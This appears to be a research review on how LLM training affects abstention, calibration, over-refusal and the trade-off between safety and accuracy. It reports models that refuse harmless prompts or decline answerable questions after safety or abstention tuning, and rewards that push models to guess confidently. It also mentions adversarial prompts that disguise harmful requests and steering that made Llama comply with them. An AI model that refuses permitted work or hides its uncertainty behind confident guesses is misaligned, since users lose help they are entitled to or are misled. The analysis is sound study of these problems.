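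The main measure is *abstention recall*, which is how often a model abstains when it should. A model could score 100% by always abstaining, so the benchmark also includes answerable questions. Models rarely abstained on those, which makes recall more informative. Among 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing context. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

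Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved Tülu 3's abstention in most situations, but abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few examples of such questions. Over the same two stages, the share of confident errors on trivia rose tenfold. A model can learn to point out a false premise while becoming too sure of its answers to ordinary questions.

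Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced abstention, and results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. This is probably because the training rewards definite answers and gives nothing for declining, as do scoring systems that encourage guessing.

The benchmark also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning versions were on average 24% worse at abstaining, including on mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training. They were trained mainly to imitate the written reasoning of other models, so reinforcement learning on their own answers can't be the direct cause. They may have picked up those models' tendency to always reach an answer.

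When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the Qwen-based model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed about the same on one mathematics set and worsened on another. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. All the models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

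### Studies that isolate safety examples

Experiments with mathematics-only training show that overconfidence can develop without safety examples, but safety examples might still add to it. The Tülu 3 comparisons don't show whether safety examples do so during supervised fine-tuning or DPO, because they didn't include versions trained with and without safety data.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) isolates the effect of safety examples, but it measures over-refusal, not whether models' confidence in factual answers is calibrated. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned from adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. Afterwards, the larger model refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written in a similar style, up from 20–22%. The smaller model's refusal rate rose from 14–22% to 90–94%. Training on the hardest prompts raised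 refusals at least six times as much as a control run did in the larger model, and at least 11 times as much in the smaller one. The safety data therefore caused most of the over-refusal.

Son and colleagues measured how safety tuning changed refusals and errors on factual questions, but they didn't measure confidence. Researchers could fill this gap by training two copies of a model on the same general data for the same number of steps, adding safety examples to only one. They could then compare the copies' calibration on harmless questions, and how well each copy's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A difference in expected calibration error (ECE) that temperature scaling removed would be less serious than worse ranking, which rescaling can't repair.

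## Training a model to say it does not know

Knowledge tuning needs different examples for each model, because "I don't know" is the right reply only if that model lacks the answer. Developers can use the same safety examples for any model. This difference may explain why knowledge tuning raised selective accuracy in all six of Son and colleagues' comparisons while safety tuning had mixed effects.

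### Labels from a model's own mistakes

Many later methods build on a procedure that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, tested on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters:

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference and sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. The researchers relabel the questions it got wrong to express uncertainty.
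4. They fine-tune the model on both groups.

In the default version, relabelled examples keep the true answer and add "I am unsure", so the model can learn both the answer and its own uncertainty. Another version replaces the answer with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown". A third sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers count as uncertain.

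Labels based on one answer per question are noisy. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the question has a 30% chance of being put in the wrong group. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and set a cut-off for how many had to be right. The cut-off works like the threshold in Chow's rule, and by default they required all ten. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so about two-thirds of such questions would be labelled "I don't know".

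Supervised training on these labels made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model decline most questions it couldn't answer, but also some that it could. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem with preference training. They trained the model to prefer a right answer over "I don't know" when it knew the answer, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer when it didn't.

R-Tuning can also make a model give far fewer right answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions, it answered everything and got 64% right. R-Tuning therefore cut wrong answers from 36% of all questions to 6%, but right answers also fell, from 64% to 38%.

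The refusals matched the original model's gaps well, since it had been right on only about 11% of the questions that the R-Tuning model declined. But the ordinary fine-tuned model must have been right on at least 35% of them. It got 64% of all questions right, and at most 44 percentage points of that can come from questions that the R-Tuning model answered. R-Tuning therefore taught the model to decline many questions that it could have answered correctly after ordinary fine-tuning.

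The method also requires a model that has some relevant knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter model answered only 6% of the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and got 22% of those right, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Why one model's labels do not suit another

Suppose researchers label 100 questions with one model and use the labels to train another. Each model can answer 60 of the questions, but only 45 of these are the same.

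| | Labelling model is right | Labelling model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model would be right | 45 (learns to answer) | 15 (learns to withhold a right answer) |
| Trained model would be wrong | 15 (learns to guess) | 25 (learns to decline) |

If the trained model followed these labels perfectly but learned no new facts, it would answer 60 questions and get 45 right, a selective accuracy of 75%. With its own labels, it could reach 100% at the same coverage. Labels from a stronger model would push it to guess at questions it can't answer, while labels from a weaker one would push it to withhold answers it knows. Cheng and colleagues found that labels from other models made their results worse.

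Using labels borrowed from another model does limited harm when both models find the same questions hard, as they often do. But a model trained on such labels mainly learns which questions are hard in general, and would learn little about its own gaps.

### Conflicts in the training data

Labels from the right model can still contradict each other. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conflicts that make tuned models decline to answer too often, and proposes a method, CRaFT, to reduce both.

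Zhu and colleagues call the first a *static conflict*. A model may represent two questions about minor physicists almost identically, yet get one right and the other wrong. Training then teaches it to answer one and decline the other. They found many "I don't know" examples whose internal representation had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of a question labelled as known.

CRaFT addresses the problem by using certainty as well as correctness to select training questions. It keeps the questions the model tends to get right if its answers are among the most certain, and the questions it tends to get wrong if its answers are among the least certain. This separates the two groups, but it also removes confident errors from the training data. Users would find these errors the hardest to spot, and the model gets no practice at declining the questions that produce them.

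In a *dynamic conflict*, the model's knowledge changes during training but the labels don't. To find such questions, Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then tested it again. On MMLU, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had given the right option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions. After this fine-tuning, the probability had risen on 69% of them, though some of these rises were too small to change the answer. CRaFT drops such questions from the "I don't know" group and trains the original model on the remaining data. On TriviaQA, where correctness was measured as the share of ten sampled answers that were right, only 12% to 23% of the low-scoring questions improved.

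The table compares CRaFT with plain relabelling by correctness, using Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the shares of right and wrong answers, followed by selective accuracy. The models in the last two columns were trained on TriviaQA, so Natural Questions tests whether the skill transfers.

| | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% / 33.1% (67%) | 66.8% / 33.2% (67%) | 40.3% / 59.7% (40%) |
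| Plain relabelling | 63.9% / 21.6% (75%) | 45.4% / 13.2% (77%) | 17.2% / 25.6% (40%) |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% (85%) | 43.5% / 10.9% (80%) | 19.0% / 27.5% (41%) |

CRaFT was designed to reduce needless refusals, but on MMLU it declined 37% of the questions, compared with 14% for plain relabelling, and gave fewer right answers. However, it removed more wrong answers than right ones, so it scores higher than plain relabelling on MMLU when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.9 points or more.

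On Natural Questions, both methods made the model decline more than half the questions with almost no gain in selective accuracy, which is what random refusal would produce. The labels may still have helped, because ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA lowered selective accuracy on Natural Questions to 30%. But telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know worked better than either kind of training. With that instruction, the model answered 31.1% of questions correctly and 38.6% incorrectly, a selective accuracy of 45%.

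Models can also lose knowledge during training. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem and handing it over. They took the labels from the initial model and retested each model's ability after training. Models fine-tuned to output only the decision kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, so the labels no longer matched what they could solve. Reinforcement learning with the same labels preserved about 100% of performance. Mixing ordinary problems into the supervised training also preserved the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's mathematics performance, but its decisions scored 0.75 on a measure that weighs both choices equally, compared with 0.85 after reinforcement learning.

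### How a reward can favour declining

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels altogether by scoring the answers that the model gives as it trains. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, two refusals and four wrong answers. The table shows the advantages under a reward that scores refusals the same as wrong answers, and under one that scores them between wrong and right answers.

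| Response | Number | Right/wrong reward | Advantage | Right/decline/wrong reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Declined | 2 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The right/wrong reward reduces the probability of refusals and wrong answers equally. With the three-way reward, refusals become more likely because they earn 0, which is above the group mean of −0.25.

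If the same model later gives four right answers, two refusals and two wrong ones, the mean rises to +0.25 and the advantage of declining falls to −0.30. The incentive therefore changes as the model learns, without any relabelling. Declining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is Chow's rule at λ = 1. If declining earns d points instead of 0, it is better than answering when the model's chance of being right, p, is below (1 + d)/2.

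In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this three-way reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They write that training discourages refusals when a group of responses includes at least one right answer, but under their formula this happens only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
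|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 40% |
| Right/wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Right/decline/wrong reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |

With the right/wrong reward, the model stopped declining to answer. The three-way reward led to 4 percentage points fewer right answers than the right/wrong reward, but 41 points fewer wrong ones. The skill also transferred to Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on. Wrong answers there fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while right answers hardly changed (43.9% to 43.8%). At λ = 3, however, the trained model would still score below zero on CRAG, as one might expect from a reward that sets the penalty for errors at 1.

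In other runs, the results depended on the size of the reward for declining and on which questions earned it. When the model could consult retrieved documents, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lowered wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and right ones from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it further to 0.5 lowered wrong answers by only another 3.6 points and right ones by 6.1. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for declining any question that the initial model had failed in all 256 attempts. The score at λ = 1 fell from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to labels that no longer matched the model's knowledge, another case of the dynamic conflict.

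The reward also depends on a reliable judge. When a simple rule replaced the language model that judged the answers, the trained model declined 96% of the questions and got none right. If a rule marks correct answers as wrong because of their wording, the model learns that answering is never rewarded.

R-Tuning a model on CRAG hurt its performance in math. Before this training, the model solved 83.0% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The R-Tuned version declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%, while the version trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG also cut the score, to 16.3%, so R-Tuning probably removed much of the model's ability to solve the problems, in addition to making it decline them.

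### Larger models

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but the three-way reward also worked on two larger ones. For Qwen2.5 32B, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and right answers rose by 2 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, Wei and colleagues report averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score at λ = 1 |
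|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 50.7% | 28.6% | 64% | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-way reward | 50.9% | 21.0% | 71% | 29.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 70% | 36.8 |

The trained Llama was about as reliable as GPT-5 when it answered, but it answered fewer questions. It improved less than the 8-billion-parameter model, which had more errors to remove. Cheng and colleagues also found that supervised knowledge tuning worked better at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, with 5.8% more correct decisions about whether to answer. Neither study tested the method on a model as capable as the strongest current models.

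### When a model declines everything

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward that two small models received for declining to answer, using groups of eight responses. The questions came from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The second column below is calculated as (1 + d)/2, and each of the last two columns gives the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

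| Reward for declining | Declining pays if p is below | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

Jha and colleagues suggest that Qwen coped better because larger models are better calibrated, but its higher accuracy may be a simpler explanation. Under the formula, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by answering everything while its overall accuracy is above the threshold, and by declining everything once it is below. Granite was right 46.8% of the time without the fifth option, and its refusals jumped when the threshold went from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, above every threshold in the table. A developer who wants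 selective refusals should therefore check the model's accuracy before choosing the reward.

Qwen learned to decline selectively. At a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, but the share of all questions it got right fell by almost 20 points from the original model's 67.5%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than about 10 points could be due to chance.

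The method failed on open-ended mathematics for another reason. Granite declined only 0.03% of these problems before training, even when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain a refusal, so the reward would have almost no refusals to reinforce. After training, the model solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and declined none.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for declining, the model was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and declined 39%. With R-Tuning labels instead of random ones, it was right on 21% and wrong on 34%. The worse result may not be due to the labels being model-specific, because about 60% of the R-Tuning examples were refusals, twice the share in the random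 data. The version that never declined did better than both, with a selective accuracy of 66%, so learning to solve more problems had helped more than learning to decline.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right and leave the decision about declining for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

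reward = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the *Brier score*. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.64.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating its confidence honestly and choosing the answer most likely to be right.

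Not every scoring rule for confidence has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the average reward for an honest answer is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 65%. The model could then do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples.

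| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right/wrong reward, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved both this and calibration, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The model still answers every question, so the training doesn't reduce coverage, and a developer can choose a confidence threshold afterwards and change it for each use. But the calibration error on unfamiliar tests is still high, at 0.21, so a 75% threshold could let through far more errors than it should.

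The model trained with the right/wrong reward still had information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the probabilities of its answer tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. But the probabilities were badly calibrated, with an error of 0.36, and on the other tests they separated right from wrong answers less well than RLCR's confidence did (0.60 against 0.68).

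### A separate threshold for each kind of refusal

All of these methods give the model one way of declining. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 3 8B to begin each response with a special token that marks it as an answer or a refusal. A developer can then make the model refuse whenever the probability of the refusal token exceeds a chosen threshold. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, the model replied that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold was low, but gave the year 1952 when the threshold was high.

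In another version, the model has five refusal tokens, one for each category in the CoCoNot dataset: safety, incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat it as a person. Jain and colleagues blocked one token at a time to see whether the categories were independent. This generally reduced refusals in the matching category and had little effect on the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person. Many of these, such as requests for stock tips, also fit another category, so the model could still refuse them with a different token.

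Separate thresholds also avoided some needless refusals. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two categories raised correct refusals from 85% to 90% in one and from 86% to 94% in the other. Refusals of harmless lookalike questions stayed at about 12%, and safety refusals at about 99%. In the model with a single refusal token, the same threshold raised lookalike refusals from 13% to 23%.

These results show that a developer can adjust safety refusals separately from refusals of several kinds of unanswerable question, but they don't show the same for knowledge abstention on ordinary facts. CoCoNot's labels depend only on the question, so none of its categories marks the facts that this Llama model had failed to learn. The probability of a refusal token estimates whether the training data would call for a refusal, not whether an answer would be wrong. A token for knowledge abstention would need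 labels like R-Tuning's, and Jain and colleagues didn't test one.

The token doesn't fully control the response either. On the CoCoNot test, the automatic judge classified 46 of the 323 responses that began with the answer token as refusals, and 29 of the 1,048 that began with the refusal token as answers.

Training a model to refuse one kind of question can also make it refuse factual questions. Jain and colleagues added about 2,000 refusals to an ordinary dataset, all for questions that were ambiguous about time or concerned events after the model's training data ended. Refusals on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to 15%. A refusal token limited this increase when there were few refusal examples, but helped less as their number grew. Adding an equal number of similar questions with ordinary answers prevented the increase.

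## Whether safety and accuracy rise together or trade off

Safety tuning made Llama 3 8B decline more trivia questions and answer fewer of them correctly. But developers also release models that improve in both safety and accuracy. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-5 as more resistant to misuse and less likely to hallucinate than earlier models. Both findings can be right, because changing one model's safety training is a different test from comparing many models.

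Three invented models show how the two tests can give opposite results:

| Model | Accuracy before safety tuning | Accuracy after | Harmful requests refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| Medium | 60% | 56% | 60% | 80% |
| Large | 80% | 76% | 70% | 90% |

Safety tuning lowers every model's accuracy by four points. Yet among the finished models, those that refuse more harmful requests are also more accurate, because more capable models score higher on both.

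To see when this happens, let k be a model's capability and t the amount of safety tuning it has had, and write

accuracy = k − δt

safety = constant + γk + βt

If k and t vary independently, the covariance between the two scores is

Cov(accuracy, safety) = γ · Var(k) − δβ · Var(t)

Tuning lowers accuracy whenever δ is positive, but the covariance between accuracy and safety is still positive if the models differ enough in capability. In the table, δ is 4, β is 20 and γ is 0.5. Their correlation is +0.53 across all six versions, but −1 among versions with the same capability.

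### The cost of safety tuning in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect within single models that reason at length before answering. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model further trained on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal answers every harmful question with the same short piece of thinking and a flat refusal, while SafeChain has the model reason at length before it responds.

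They then tested each version on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They also used a classifier to judge each version's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
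| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had raised accuracy by 23 points and harmful replies by 44 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful replies, but left the model less accurate than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful replies. Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a *safety tax* and suspect it is unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

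Results for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model suggest that a given gain in safety does not always come with the same loss of accuracy. The table shows how many points each model's GPQA score and rate of harmful replies fell.

| Model and safety data | GPQA points lost | Fall in harmful replies | GPQA points lost per 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 | 3.9 |
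| s1.1-32B, SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| LIMO 32B, DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 5.2 |
| LIMO 32B, SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | (no fall) |

Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points and made it no safer. The DeepSeek model lost the least accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, so the training text was closer to what the smaller model would write itself.

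It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from the safety content. The main comparison does not include a model trained for five passes on 1,000 harmless examples, and narrow training can do great damage without any safety data, as it did to a Llama model's mathematical ability in Wei and colleagues' tests. DirectRefusal also trains the model to reason briefly, which could lower its accuracy on problems that need long reasoning.

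DirectRefusal uses the same short reasoning in every example, and the repetition might do more harm than the brevity. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy.

The accuracy scores don't show whether the DirectRefusal model lost its ability to solve problems or started refusing them. Wrong answers would mislead a user, but refusals would not.

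### Attempts to reduce the tax

Researchers have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by changing the safety data, which parameters training can alter, and the reward. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes one method that builds examples to activate what the model already knows about safety, and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best among several methods in one comparison. It adds that a slight loss remained even with the methods that helped.

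*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moderate difficulty suits group relative policy optimization because when a prompt is so easy or so hard that every response earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

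*SAVeR$^2$* defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model just before safety alignment. This is the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release the tuned model, but it includes any drop that the same amount of training on harmless data would have caused. Zhang and colleagues' FalseReject experiments came closer to isolating the effect of the safety data, and showed little change in MMLU scores for models that answered without long reasoning.

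### Steering a model towards truthfulness

If safety and accuracy trade off, making a model more truthful might also make it less safe. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. They first trained the model to give false answers to TruthfulQA questions, using a small set of added weights that could shift its internal state in only one direction. They then shifted its internal state in the opposite direction at several strengths. The last two columns show how often the model gave unsafe replies to two sets of harmful requests.

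| Push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (towards false answers) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At full strength, accuracy nearly doubled and the model complied with about three-quarters of AdvBench's harmful requests. At strength 2, accuracy rose 1.2 points, while unsafe replies on AdvBench rose only 1.4 points. The accuracy gain may be noise, since accuracy fell slightly at strength 1. Between strengths 2 and 3, unsafe replies rose more than five points for each point of accuracy gained.

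A strong push might simply damage the model, and refusals could be the first thing to break. Some of the published replies support this, because they have broken phrases such as "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy" where a refusal would normally begin, then continue as fluent instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report testing the steered model's general ability. They also do not report comparing the push with random ones of the same size, which would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

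The TruthfulQA score may have risen because the model declined less often; general damage can't easily explain the rise. The unsteered Llama scored 34.8% on TruthfulQA when it had to pick the true answer from a list, far above the 14.4% in the steering experiment, so the two tests must use different scoring. If the steering experiment counted evasive replies as failures, steering that made the model less evasive would raise both accuracy and harmful compliance without making it any better at telling true from false. Running the steered model on the multiple-choice version, where it can't decline, would test this.

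Two established methods for making models more truthful also made Llama 3 more likely to comply with harmful requests. One strengthens attention heads associated with true answers, and the other edits the model's internal state along a learned "truthful" direction. With the attention-head method, Llama 2 chat models gave unsafe replies to 26% of AdvBench requests at 7 billion parameters, 9% at 13 billion and 21% at 70 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues give no rates for the unsteered models alongside these figures. Still, the effect appeared with three methods, so it is less likely to be specific to one direction.

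Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. For each head, they measured how much switching it off lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer and of a right one, and subtracted:

influence = drop for the wrong answer − drop for the right answer

A positive value means that the head supports the wrong answer. Repeating the calculation with harmful replies and refusals showed that some heads mattered in both calculations. Disabling the 20 strongest overlapping heads made the model comply with more harmful requests, but this was to be expected because those heads were chosen partly for their role in refusals. The result doesn't show that the same heads cause false answers. Testing that would require measuring factual accuracy with the heads disabled.

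Their proposed remedy is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. During fine-tuning on commonsense questions, they removed the part of each update g that would alter the features involved in refusal:

g′ = g − (projection of g onto the refusal features)

| Llama 3 8B | Commonsense accuracy | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Unsafe replies, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
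| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 80.8% | 33.2% | 2.9% |
| With refusal features protected | 82.7% | 36.5% | 0.6% |

The protected model learned the new task without losing truthfulness or safety. The changes on TruthfulQA are small, but multiple-choice accuracy also rose for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 47.3% to 49.3%. The choice of features mattered for safety. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave Llama about the same commonsense accuracy, but 3.1% of its replies were still unsafe.

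Other evidence points the opposite way from the steering result. TruthfulQA scores fell when Wollschläger and colleagues removed the refusal direction, but they should have risen if refusal simply suppressed true answers. Strong interventions on either safety or accuracy can damage the other, but not always in the way a trade-off would predict.

### Rewarding safe answers in place of refusals

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to comply or decline based on how dangerous the request looks. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with *safe-completions*, a training method based on the safety of the reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about the written safety policy. In reinforcement learning, it loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to the severity of the potential harm, and gains reward for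 helping directly or indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative.

One way to combine the two goals is to multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score. With invented scores for a request to explain how to pick a front-door lock, the rewards might be:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tutorial | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
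| How such locks work, and how to find a locksmith | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Training favors the partial answer, which encourages the model to say as much as it safely can. This matters most for *dual-use* requests, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

OpenAI found that safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The remaining failures were also less severe. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence for the method.

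These gains in safety and helpfulness don't show that the additional answers are true. If a model starts answering questions it used to refuse, its selective accuracy rises only if the new answers are right more often than its existing ones. In Zahraei and colleagues' survey experiment, the answers behind refusals were about as accurate as the ones models gave, which suggests the two rates could be similar. General explanations may also be easier to get right than precise instructions. But a judge of helpfulness may give a confident mistake a high score, much as the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. An experiment on factual accuracy would have to apply refusal training and safe-completion training to the same starting model and check the facts in both sets of replies.

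Some researchers keep the refusal but try to make it more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's internal state so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives. The model would answer the same share of the original questions, but the added explanations could contain errors.

### Correlations between models

Comparisons across models mix the effects of safety training with differences in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined each model's results on ability tests into a single capability score and correlated it with the model's safety scores. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, training compute, or both.

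| Relation to general capability | Areas of safety |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Truthfulness, alignment, scalable oversight, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Weak | Calibration, bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Negative | Sycophancy, weaponization risk |

A developer who reports that a new model is more capable and more truthful may therefore be measuring largely the same improvement twice. The weak correlation for calibration fits the evidence from training stages, where accuracy and calibration often changed independently. The negative correlation for weaponization risk is also unsurprising, because a model with more knowledge of biology and chemistry has more information that could help someone cause harm.

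These correlations come from models released by 2024 and depend on how developers trained them. Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models from the same period, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. That link also depends on how the models were trained. As the invented example shows, even a strong correlation does not establish the effect of tuning unless the comparison holds capability fixed.

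### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Two of the tests measured hallucination. In one, the models had to give facts about real people, such as birth dates and doctoral advisers, and any reply containing an error counted as a hallucination. The other was SimpleQA. The models couldn't search the web in either test.

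The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions and gave few wrong answers. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct replies as the Claude models, but also hallucinated more. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, had the best results on that test.

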